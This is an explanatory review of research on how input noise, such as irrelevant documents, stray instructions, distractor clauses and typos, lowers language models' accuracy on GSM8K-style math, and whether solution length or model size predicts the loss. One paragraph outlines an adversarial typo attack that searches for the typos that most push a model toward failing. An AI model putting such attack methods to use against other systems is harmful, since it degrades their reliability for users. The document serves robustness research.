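# Reasoning under input noise: number of solution steps versus model size

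## What input noise, solution steps and model size mean here

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often solve a math problem when the prompt states it plainly but get the same problem wrong when the prompt also contains an unrelated article, a misleading remark or a few typing errors. Researchers call a change to the prompt that leaves the correct answer the same input noise, or a perturbation. Since about 2023, they have measured how much input noise reduces accuracy and tried to explain why the reduction is large or small. They have repeatedly considered two possible factors, the number of steps the problem needs and the size of the model.

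Much of this work uses GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K). *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. People wrote the problems, and each comes with a solution in ordinary sentences. OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

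In one test problem, Claire makes a three-egg omelet every morning, and the solver must find how many dozens of eggs she eats in four weeks. The reference solution, which *ClozeMath* (2025) reprints, has three sentences: 3 × 7 = 21 eggs a week, 21 × 4 = 84 eggs in four weeks, and 84 / 12 = 7 dozen.

### Claire's eggs, with noise

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, added noise to this same problem in several ways. The crudest was to follow the question with irrelevant Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, filling up to 90% of the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. A linking sentence wrongly tells the model that this material may be useful.

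A stray instruction is much shorter. For example, the sentence "Add the name of a color before every adjective" follows the question about the eggs. Obeying it changes the wording of the answer but not the number.

The same researchers also added related but useless detail, such as making Claire a fitness enthusiast who likes to start her day with protein. Each tested model wrote its own details from a few examples, so different models faced different noise. The padded version of Claire's problem ends with an instruction to consider her daily consumption and the number of weeks, which is closer to a hint than a distraction. A distractor in the stricter sense is added information that looks usable but is not needed, typically including a number (say, that Claire's neighbor buys 5 eggs every Tuesday). Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant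 Context*, built an early distractor benchmark, GSM-IC, from 100 of the easier GSM8K problems, adding one irrelevant sentence at a time.

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses four kinds of typo: a neighboring key, a doubled letter ("mornning"), a dropped letter ("omlet") and an extra space. Its algorithm finds the words with the most influence on the model's output, tries a batch of typos on them, keeps the one that most raises the probability of a refusal, and repeats. The effect on reasoning depends heavily on whether typos are chosen this way or at random. Mistral-7B solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems without typos, 39.2% with random ones and 27.1% with four chosen ones. Gemma-7B's accuracy did not fall with random typos.

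The last kind of noise sits inside the solution. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave models a question plus the opening steps of its solution, asked them to finish, and corrupted the opening in one of five ways. In Claire's case:

- A wrong calculation has her eating 3 × 7 = 24 eggs a week. A model that carries on from 24 arrives at 8 dozen.
- A change of unit restates 21 eggs as 1.75 dozen. This is true, but a model that later divides by 12 again gets the answer wrong.
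- Skipped steps jump from 21 straight to "Therefore, the answer is:".
- Extra steps pad the working with idle facts.
- A false opinion, which they call sycophancy, leaves the correct equation in place and adds that the problem's author thinks 3 × 7 is something else.

A model can ignore an irrelevant Wikipedia page in its prompt, but if the prompt contains a wrong calculation, the model has to reject part of the working it is supposed to continue. The five kinds of noise also differ in dose, meaning how much noise the prompt contains, from one mistyped letter to most of a context window. Researchers count the dose in distractors, characters or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Comparing "irrelevant text" with "typos" is therefore partly a comparison of large and small doses.

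### What counts as a step

Many GSM8K studies, including those by Shi and colleagues and Chatziveroglou and colleagues, measure the number of steps by counting the sentences in the reference solution. This gives Claire's problem three steps. The count seems fair here, because in an example from *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), a model calculates 28 days instead of 21 eggs a week and also needs three steps. But the count depends on how the writer punctuated the solution, and Cobbe and colleagues let their writers explain solutions in their own styles. Reported ranges also differ. Cobbe and colleagues give 2 to 8 steps, *TinyGSM* (2023) gives 2 to 11, and Chatziveroglou and colleagues found exactly one test problem with eleven sentences.

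Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided the punctuation problem by generating their problems by computer. Each problem starts as a dependency graph, a diagram in which every quantity is a point and arrows run from each quantity to the ones that depend on it. The number of steps is the length of the path to the quantity in the question. Distractors are extra points off that path, so adding them doesn't change the solution. This count is exact, but its unit is different. In one of their two-step samples, the first step only reads off that a campus has 3 of a certain supermarket, and the second adds 1. If reading off a given number counts as a step, Claire's problem has four steps: 3 eggs a day, then 21, 84 and 7. Studies can therefore count the same problem differently, and a five-step problem in one may be a four-step problem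 in another.

Still, both methods measure required steps, which are a property of the problem and don't depend on the model. Other researchers count written steps by dividing up the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, but there is no agreed way to divide it. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) instructs the model to begin each step with a numbered heading and counts the headings. *Efficient Long CoT Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) treats every paragraph as a step. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ROSCOE, a set of tools for scoring step-by-step reasoning.

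The larger difficulty is that the model produces the written steps, so they can change with the model, the prompt and the noise. Even without noise, they can differ from the required steps, as they do in two solutions to Claire's problem, which requires three. In an example from *FlashMem* (2026), a model correctly works out 7 dozen in three steps, then adds a "final verification" in which it reasons that Claire is making the eggs, not eating them, and answers 0. A model in *ClozeMath* extends the sum to a full year and ends with 84 dozen. A long written solution may mean that the problem was hard, that the model is wordy, or that it has already made a mistake. Wang and colleagues note that more written steps often go with harder items. We can therefore learn little about required steps from a finding about written steps unless the problem was held fixed.

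### Model size

Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all of its parameters to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few, so it has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters active for each token. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal list DeepSeek v3.2 at 685 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and Llama 4 Scout at 109 billion and 17 billion. Llama 4 Scout is therefore larger than a dense 70-billion-parameter model by total count but much smaller by active count.

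Studies differ on whether they report a model's size as total or active parameters. Gan and colleagues list Mixtral-8×7B by its total parameters, 47 billion, while Chatziveroglou and colleagues list the larger Mixtral-8x22B by its active parameters, 39 billion. Pooling the two sets of results by these figures would rank the larger model below the smaller one.

Developers of closed models don't publish their parameter counts. Five of the thirteen models in *Fragile Thoughts* are closed. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal took a figure of about 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini from a news article. They sorted the other four into small, medium and large, and entered these sizes as 500 billion, 1.2 trillion and 2 trillion. They argue that errors matter little because they plot size on a logarithmic scale, which is partly right. Their scale runs from 3 billion to 2 trillion, so a guess that is off by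 a factor of two shifts a model by about a tenth of the range, but one that is off by a factor of ten shifts it by more than a third.

### Two ways to measure the loss

Clean accuracy is the share of problems a model solves without input noise, and noisy accuracy is the share it solves with noise. Absolute loss is clean accuracy minus noisy accuracy, in percentage points. Relative loss is absolute loss divided by clean accuracy, or the fraction of the model's correct answers lost under noise.

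Absolute and relative loss in accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose noise lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 80% and another's from 40% to 28%. The first model loses 15 points and the second loses 12, so the second is more robust by absolute loss. But the first has lost 16% of its correct answers and the second 30%, so the first is more robust by relative loss.

This happens with real data too. Gan and colleagues reported GSM8K accuracy for four small models, averaged over attacks of one, two, four and eight typos:

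| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 2.5 billion | 15.1% | 8.1% | 7.0 points | 46% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.7 billion | 27.3% | 16.7% | 10.6 points | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 43.7% | 30.1% | 13.6 points | 31% |
| Gemma-7B | 8.5 billion | 39.9% | 32.1% | 7.8 points | 20% |

Relative loss falls with every increase in model size, while absolute loss rises and then drops back. These results can't establish anything about the effect of size, because they cover only four models from three families, and three of the models are close in size. They do show that the choice of measure can determine the conclusion.

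It isn't always obvious whether a study has measured absolute or relative loss. Shi and colleagues report a "normalized accuracy", and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal a "robustness". Both are noisy accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so relative loss is one minus either of them. Chatziveroglou and colleagues report a "percentage difference in number of correct answers", which is an absolute loss, although the name sounds relative. They tested 56 problems at a time, and their figures for single models are all multiples of 1/56, allowing for rounding errors. The figures would not all be multiples of 1/56 if they had been divided by each model's own clean score.

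Neither measure works well near the ends of the scale. A model that solves 15% of the clean problems can't lose more than 15 points, however bad the noise. This is a floor effect, and the floor is higher on multiple-choice tests because guessing gets some answers right. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, eight typos lowered Gemma-2B's score from 34.1% to 22.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The floor can also distort comparisons between short and long problems. If a model solves 90% of two-step problems and 20% of eight-step problems, and noise destroys 30% of its correct answers in each group, it loses 27 points on the short problems and 6 on the long ones. Someone comparing only points would conclude that long problems resist noise better.

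Scores near the maximum cause the same problem, called a ceiling effect. In the wrong-calculation test in *Fragile Thoughts*, nearly every model finishes at least 95% of the clean partial solutions, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also cap their ratio at 1. Gemma 3 4B went from 95% to 97% when they added extra steps, and they recorded 1.000 instead of 1.02. On 100 problems, a two-point change in either direction is probably luck, but the cap removes only the rises. When contractors re-solved a sample of GSM8K problems, they still disagreed on 1.7% of them, so the benchmark's own ceiling is a little below 100%.

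### Why steps and size looked like good bets

The number of steps might matter because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. If each step carries its own risk of error, the chance of getting every step right falls with each added step. Cobbe and colleagues had already observed that solutions that go wrong quickly become unrecoverable. Chatziveroglou and colleagues expected noise to make this worse, since a small disruption could throw off a long line of reasoning.

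Size might be expected to help because larger models do better on most tasks. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 175-billion-parameter model did much better than smaller ones. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that a model would need 10 quadrillion parameters to solve 80% of the problems with their basic training method. Two years later, *TinyGSM* passed 80% with small models, using better training data and a second model to check the answers. Size was therefore a poor measure of ability even on clean problems, and doing better on clean problems does not by itself mean losing less accuracy to noise.

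Researchers have since taken four positions on what determines how much performance a model loses to noise. Chatziveroglou and colleagues hold that neither the number of required steps nor model size predicts the loss. Yang and colleagues hold that the loss is larger when a problem needs more steps. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal hold that larger models lose less, but only under some kinds of noise. Others think training matters more than size, especially whether the model is reasoning-trained, meaning its developers trained it further to write long reasoning before it answers.

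## The case that neither steps nor size predicts the loss

Chatziveroglou and colleagues predicted that noise would reduce performance more on problems with longer solutions and less in larger models. In April 2025 they reported that neither prediction held. The evidence for this position comes mostly from their one small experiment, so its strength depends on how small an effect the experiment could have detected.

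### The experiment

The study covers thirteen models, all from 2024. Eight have known parameter counts: three Llama models from Meta, two Gemma models from Google, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral, and Command R+ from Cohere. The other five are closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each experiment used 56 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, because running them all was too expensive. The sample kept the mix of short and long problems close to that of the full set. Each model answered each problem once per kind of noise, with answers limited to 2,000 tokens. Runs were repeated two or three times only when an output was visibly invalid or the clean results looked inconsistent. Selective repeats can bias a comparison a little, since only some wrong answers get a second chance.

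The tests used four kinds of noise: irrelevant documents after the question, a stray instruction from a pool of about 20, related detail that the tested model wrote itself, and the last two together. The table shows the absolute loss for each in percentage points. The final column averages the three short kinds, leaving out the irrelevant documents. For Mixtral, the table lists the total of 141 billion parameters, from Mistral AI's *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024), rather than the 39 billion active ones.

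| Model | Parameters | Irrelevant documents | Stray instruction | Added detail | Instruction and detail | Mean of all four | Mean of the three short kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 53.6 | 8.9 | 19.6 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 15.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 39.3 | 19.6 | 5.4 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 75.0 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 28.1 | 12.5 |
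| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 42.9 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 18.8 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 83.9 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 27.2 | 8.3 |
| Command R+ | 100 billion | 67.9 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 41.1 | 32.6 | 20.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 78.6 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 21.4 | 34.8 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 51.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.6 |
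| o1-preview | unpublished | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | unpublished | not run | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 | – | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | unpublished | not run | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | – | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | unpublished | not run | 1.8 | 5.4 | 14.3 | – | 7.1 |
| Average | | 55.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 9.5 |

Irrelevant documents did by far the most damage, lowering scores by an average of 55.9 points across the ten models tested with them. (Limits on Anthropic's API kept the three Claude models out of this test.) A stray instruction lowered scores by 8.5 points and added detail by 7.0. Together they lowered scores by 12.9 points, which Chatziveroglou and colleagues describe as a 66% increase over the average of the two alone, but which is less than the sum of the two, 15.5. Command R+ raises the 12.9 average because it lost 23 of its 56 answers under the combination.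 Without it, the average is 10.6.

To test the first prediction, they grouped the problems by required steps and averaged the losses over all models. The loss from each kind of noise stayed roughly constant as the number of steps rose, varying by five to ten percentage points. They suggest that models may rely on a core set of reasoning strategies that hold up under some kinds of noise however complex the problem is. The loss would then depend on how a model "processes and filters the information" rather than on the solution's length. This would fit noise that impairs the model once, when it reads the prompt.

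The researchers tested the second prediction by ranking the models by their mean result across all four kinds of noise. Mixtral and Command R+, two of the largest models with known sizes, did worst. Gemma 2 27B did worse than Gemma 2 9B, and the models with 3, 7 and 9 billion parameters ranked in the middle or higher. The researchers concluded that architecture, training data or tuning probably matters more than the number of parameters.

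The paper states this conclusion more strongly in one heading, "Model size does not seem to affect performance on perturbed prompts", than in its conclusion section, which says only that size alone did not guarantee robustness. The weaker version is much easier to defend, because in the paper's own ranking the largest model of known size, Llama 3.1 405B, lost less than the other seven.

### What one cell of the table is worth

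The table's figures are absolute losses, as the entry for Llama 3.1 8B confirms. With irrelevant documents added, the model produced no answer to any of its 56 problems, a relative loss of 100%, but its entry is 75.0. Its clean accuracy must therefore have been 75.0%, or 42 of 56 problems. This is the only clean score that can be recovered exactly, because the published table gives only differences.

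With 56 problems, chance moves each score a good deal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out the usual formulas. If a model's accuracy is *p* on *N* independent problems, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a model at 90% on 56 problems, this is 4.0 points. A loss is a difference between two scores, and if the clean and noisy runs used different problems, the two variances add:

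√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 56) = 0.067

A fall from 90% to 80% has a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. Only 11 of the 39 losses under the three short kinds of noise are larger than that margin.

The margin is narrower if the clean and noisy runs used the same problems, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. Suppose noise made a model miss six problems it had solved and solve none it had missed. Its loss is 10.7 points, with a margin of about 8. If it instead missed eight and solved two new ones, the loss is the same but the margin is about 11. Chatziveroglou and colleagues say they selected 56 problems at random for each experiment and assumed the samples would be about equally hard. This suggests that each experiment used a fresh sample, but they don't say outright whether a noisy run shared its problems with the clean run.

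Even these margins are probably too small. The formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which works poorly with few data points. In simulations with 100 problems, Bowyer and colleagues found that 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for samples this small.

Researchers in a larger GSM8K study rewrote 100 problems 50 times each, with new names and numbers, and reported that accuracy fell across 25 models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models using a statistical model that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8. The original study had 5,000 rewritten problems, compared with 56 here.

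The averages in the bottom row are more reliable than any single cell because they pool hundreds of answers. A 55.9-point loss would be hard to explain by chance. But the argument about size is less certain because it compares individual models, as is the argument about steps, which divides the 56 problems into still smaller groups.

### Irrelevant documents: different doses and missing answers

The column for irrelevant documents has other problems that a larger sample would not fix. The documents filled up to 90% of each model's context window, so a model with a larger window could receive more noise. Together hosted seven of the models, and Rust Digger's *Together AI Provider Integration* includes a third-party copy of its catalogue. The copy lists a window of 8,192 tokens for both Gemma models, 32,768 for Mistral 7B, 65,536 for Mixtral and about 131,000 for the three Llama models. If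 those were the windows in use, 90% is about 7,400 tokens for Gemma, 29,500 for Mistral 7B, 59,000 for Mixtral and 118,000 for Llama. The Llama models could then have received sixteen times as much noise as the Gemma models.

Equal doses can produce a different ranking. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted the same amount of text, taken from Paul Graham's essays, into GSM8K problems for two of these models:

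| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss at 7,500 tokens | Loss at 15,000 tokens | Loss at 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8% | 5.4 points | 9.0 points | 12.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6% | 27.2 points | 28.9 points | 34.2 points |

In the study by Du and colleagues, Mistral 7B lost almost three times as much as Llama 3.1 8B at the largest dose. In the study by Chatziveroglou and colleagues, Llama lost more, 75.0 points to Mistral's 39.3. Mistral's dose and loss were nearly the same in both studies (the doses were 29,500 and 30,000 tokens), but Llama's dose was up to four times larger in Chatziveroglou and colleagues' study. The comparison is loose, because Du and colleagues also gave the models worked reasoning steps for each problem and put the essays between the problem and the final question. Still, the simplest explanation is that Llama did so badly in Chatziveroglou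 and colleagues' study because it received so much more text.

The amount of noise can't be the whole explanation, though. The two Gemma models have the same context window, but the larger one lost 83.9 points and the smaller one lost 42.9. Filling 90% of their 8,192-token windows also left only about 800 tokens for the answer, while other models could use 2,000.

Token count may be the wrong measure of how much noise an input contains. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence, at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When the surrounding sentences had the same form as the hidden one, and many gave the river a different code, accuracy fell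 to between 11% and 21% for texts of 8,000 tokens or more.

That task is retrieval, and length alone seems to harm reasoning more. Du and colleagues found that 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K by 30 points, nearly as much as the essays did. Liu found that 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MMLU from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it by only 1.6 points. So both the length of the noise and its content can matter. Chatziveroglou and colleagues held neither constant. They drew their noise from about 100 Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, and a larger window could contain a different mix of text as well as more of it.

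Many of the failures under this noise also don't look like failed reasoning. On average, the models gave no answer about 30% of the time, versus 1% or 2% under the other kinds of noise. In one example, Travis has 61 apps on his tablet, deletes 9 and downloads 18 more. Without noise, the model correctly answers 70. With the documents added, it never mentions the apps. It summarizes an article on a military medal, then discusses the International Date Line and several politicians, and finally repeats the same passage about Jules Verne and Umberto Eco until it runs out of tokens, which Chatziveroglou and colleagues call a "death spiral".

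Llama 3.1 8B gave no answer on any problem, and Mistral 7B gave none on about 30%. If the average over all ten models was 30%, the other nine failed to answer about 22% of the time, and missing answers could account for as many as 30 of the 55.9 points lost. Losing track of the question is a failure, but it is weak evidence about whether noise disrupts a long calculation more than a short one.

The floor effect distorts this column further. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 75 points to zero, but it still ranks as more robust than Gemma 2 27B because it could not lose more than 75 points.

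### Size without the irrelevant documents

This one column determines much of the ranking by size. It accounts for 313 of the 501 correct answers lost, or 62%, across the ten models that were tested on all four kinds of noise. Removing it leaves three kinds of noise, all short for every model, with 168 answers per model.

Without the irrelevant documents, the mean loss within the Llama family falls with size, from 15.5 points at 3 billion parameters to 12.5 at 8 billion and 3.0 at 405 billion. With those documents included, the 8-billion model had looked worse than the 3-billion one. Removing them also reverses the order of the Gemma models, with the larger going from 8.5 points worse than the smaller to 2.4 points better. Two of the comparisons that had made size look useless, or even harmful, therefore came from the irrelevant documents. The amount of this noise varied between model families,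 and the failures under it were often missing answers.

The Llama result also holds for relative loss, assuming each model had one clean score. Llama 3.1 8B's clean accuracy was 75%, so it lost 17% of its correct answers. The 405-billion model lost 51.7 points to irrelevant documents, so its clean accuracy must have been at least 51.7%, and its relative loss under the short kinds of noise was therefore below 6%. The 3-billion model lost at least 15.5% of its correct answers, whatever its clean score was.

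In this trend, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models differ by only five answers out of 168, which could easily be luck. The difference also depends on the two columns in which each model wrote its own distracting detail, and a small model may write more confusing detail. Under the stray instruction, which came from the same pool for every model, the 3-billion model lost five answers, the 8-billion model lost eight, and the 405-billion model lost three.

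The gap between the 8 and 405 billion parameter models is larger, at 9.5 points. If every run used fresh problems and the largest model's clean accuracy was about 95%, the margin of error on that gap is about 15 points, so the gap could be due to chance. If the runs shared their problems and noise never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the margin is about 6 points, which is smaller than the gap. The Llama results are therefore some evidence that a very large model loses less accuracy, but almost no evidence about the difference between two small ones.

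Larger models do not always lose less when compared across families. Command R+ lost 20.8 points under the short kinds of noise and Mixtral lost 20.2, each about twice as much as Gemma 2 9B. Mixtral also lost slightly more than Mistral 7B, from the same developer, though the difference was only four answers. Even counting only its 39 billion active parameters, Mixtral is much larger than either Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B.

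The rank correlation between total parameters and mean loss would be 1 if every larger model lost more than every smaller one, and −1 if every larger model lost less. For the eight models of known size, it is 0.12 with the irrelevant documents and −0.14 without them, both close to zero. But with so few models, the result depends heavily on which ones are included. Leaving out Command R+ and Mixtral changes −0.14 to −0.94, which would mean that larger models almost always lost less.

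There is no good reason to leave them out, since anyone who wants to predict robustness from size has to predict it for models like these too. Chatziveroglou and colleagues' weaker conclusion, that size is a poor guide across families, therefore holds. Their stronger conclusion, that size has no effect, doesn't follow, because models from different families also differ in architecture, data and training. One large gap suggests that training matters. GPT-4o lost 35 of its 56 answers to irrelevant documents, while o1-preview, a reasoning-trained model from the same company, lost two.

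### Too few long problems

The finding about steps has a simpler weakness, which is that the sample contained hardly any long problems. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, counted how many GSM8K test problems have each number of steps. Chatziveroglou and colleagues aimed for 50 problems in the same proportions, rounded up, and made sure that every group had at least one. Applying that rule to the counts by Palandye and colleagues gives exactly 56 problems, so the sample was almost certainly made up like this:

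| Steps in the reference solution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the test set | 326 | 370 | 298 | 174 | 88 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Problems in the sample | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Forty of the 56 problems have four steps or fewer, and only five have seven or more. The groups with eight, nine and eleven steps contain one problem each, so a single model's loss in any of these groups can only be 100, zero or minus 100 points.

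Averaging over thirteen models helps less than it seems to, because the test set has just one eleven-step problem. The "loss at eleven steps" therefore measures only how the models did on that problem. If one model gets it wrong instead of right, the average moves by 7.7 points, about as much as the whole variation that Chatziveroglou and colleagues describe as modest. Suppose each model's chance of solving the problem falls from 90% to 80% under noise. Even if the thirteen answers were independent, the margin of error on the average loss would be about 27 points.

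Pooling the problems into two groups gives the study its best chance of finding an effect. The 40 problems with up to four steps yield 520 answers per kind of short noise, and the 16 longer ones yield 208. Assuming the same accuracies of 90% and 80%, the difference between the two groups' losses has a margin of error of about 8 points. That margin is optimistic because several models may be answering the same problem, so one awkward problem can cause many of them to fail. If the true loss doubled, from 7 points on short problems to 14 on long ones, the study could easily have missed it.

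Irrelevant documents had larger effects, but a floor effect makes them a poor test of whether the number of steps predicts the loss. Llama 3.1 8B solved no problems with irrelevant documents added, so its loss in each group equals its clean accuracy for that group.

Noise also sometimes improved answers, which could have hidden an effect of the number of steps. The prompts didn't ask for a chain of thought, and some models answered clean problems with little or no working. In one problem, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as many on Tuesday, and 41 in total over three days, and the solver must find how far he walked on Wednesday. On the clean problem, the model answered only "11", which is wrong. When the prompt also included an instruction to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, the model worked through the days in full sentences and correctly reached 13.

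Chatziveroglou and colleagues noticed this especially in Command R+, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. For those models, the recorded loss is the harm from the noise minus the benefit of writing out the steps. That benefit is probably greater on long problems than on two-step ones. If so, it would offset any extra harm on long problems and make the harm appear to depend less on the number of steps than it does.

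The losses may really be flat across problem lengths, and none of this is evidence that longer problems suffer more. But this experiment could not have distinguished a flat line from a fairly steep one. A better test needs many problems of every length and separate control over the amount of noise, which the computer-generated problems of Yang and colleagues allow.

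## The case that noise costs more when a problem needs more steps

Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that accuracy falls more steeply with added distractors when a problem needs more steps. Their benchmark, GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context), varies the number of steps and the number of distractors separately. Two older benchmarks each came close to testing the same claim. The models they tested are long out of date, but the gaps in their designs explain why Yang and colleagues designed GSM-DC as they did.

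### History: GSM-IC and GSM-Symbolic

GSM-IC, the 2023 distractor benchmark, has 100 base problems, of which 60 need two steps and 40 need three to seven. Shi and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on 4,000 versions of these problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added, and reported results separately for two-step problems and longer ones. They compared several prompting methods. In least-to-most prompting, the model lists smaller questions and then answers them in order. In program prompting, it writes a short Python program, which a computer runs.

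| Prompting method | Clean accuracy, all problems | Noisy accuracy, two steps | Noisy accuracy, more than two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% | 73.5% | 70.8% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Program | 83.0% | 59.1% | 47.4% |
| Chain of thought, majority vote of 20 answers | 96.0% | 87.6% | 90.1% |

Results were worse on longer problems under two of these methods and better under the other two. When Shi and colleagues split the problems more finely by number of steps, performance dropped clearly at four or more steps for chain-of-thought and program prompting, but not for least-to-most prompting.

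These figures are accuracies on noisy problems, and calculating the loss for each group also requires its clean accuracy. The clean scores above cover all 100 problems together. The chain-of-thought prompt failed on five clean problems, and the comparison depends on which ones. Assume that every base problem carries about the same weight. If all five were longer problems, noise lowered accuracy by 26.5 points on two-step problems and 16.7 on longer ones. If all five were two-step problems, the losses were 18.2 and 29.2 points. Least-to-most prompting lost less accuracy on longer problems than on two-step ones, unless all six of its clean failures were two-step problems.

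The prompt also changed the size of the gap between two-step and longer problems. The chain-of-thought prompt in the table contains one worked example, with a two-step solution. When Shi and colleagues used four worked examples instead, some of them longer, accuracy on noisy problems rose to 78.0% for two-step problems and fell to 69.4% for longer ones. The gap grew from under 3 points to almost 9, with the same model and problems. The long problems in GSM-IC were also unusually easy, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their methods could already solve.

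In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025, first released in October 2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues changed the length of the problems directly. They took the templates behind the 5,000 rewritten GSM8K problems that Długosz and colleagues later reanalyzed, and added clauses needed for the solution. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. One extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18. In a separate experiment, they added an irrelevant clause to the ordinary templates.

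| Model | One clause fewer | Ordinary length | One needed clause more | Two needed clauses more | Ordinary length plus a useless clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.5% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

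Both changes lowered scores, but not always for the same models. Adding two more clauses that were needed for the solution did not lower o1-preview's score, but adding one irrelevant clause lowered it by 15 points. So a model that can handle longer problems can still be sensitive to noise.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested ordinary problems with and without a useless clause, but they tested longer problems only without one. Their results therefore don't show whether the clause would have hurt performance more on longer problems.

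*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a replication from March 2026, also suggests that many of the supposedly useless clauses are ambiguous. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distractors in the same style, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released theirs. The full new set closely reproduced the original losses. GPT-5.5 then screened out distractors that a reasonable solver could mistake for part of the problem, which left only 117 of 945. On those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points.

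GPT-4o was the same August 2024 version as before, so its recovery can't be due to improvements in the model. The 117 questions are too few to reliably detect a loss of a few points, but enough to detect a loss of 30. People can disagree about which clauses count as ambiguous. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the distractors and a second AI judge kept 36%, but the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either judge.

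A longer problem gives a vague clause more quantities it might modify. Noise could then seem to hurt performance more on long problems only because those problems had become more ambiguous.

### How GSM-DC builds a problem

In GSM-DC, every sentence before the question states an equation, which leaves little room for that kind of doubt. Yang and colleagues presented the benchmark in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. A program writes each problem in three stages.

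It first draws a dependency graph and picks out a solution path with the chosen number of steps. To do this it sorts the quantities so that each one comes after everything it depends on, which also gives the order in which to solve them. One of the printed examples has a path of three quantities:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than that, which makes 4.
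- Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets, which makes 16.

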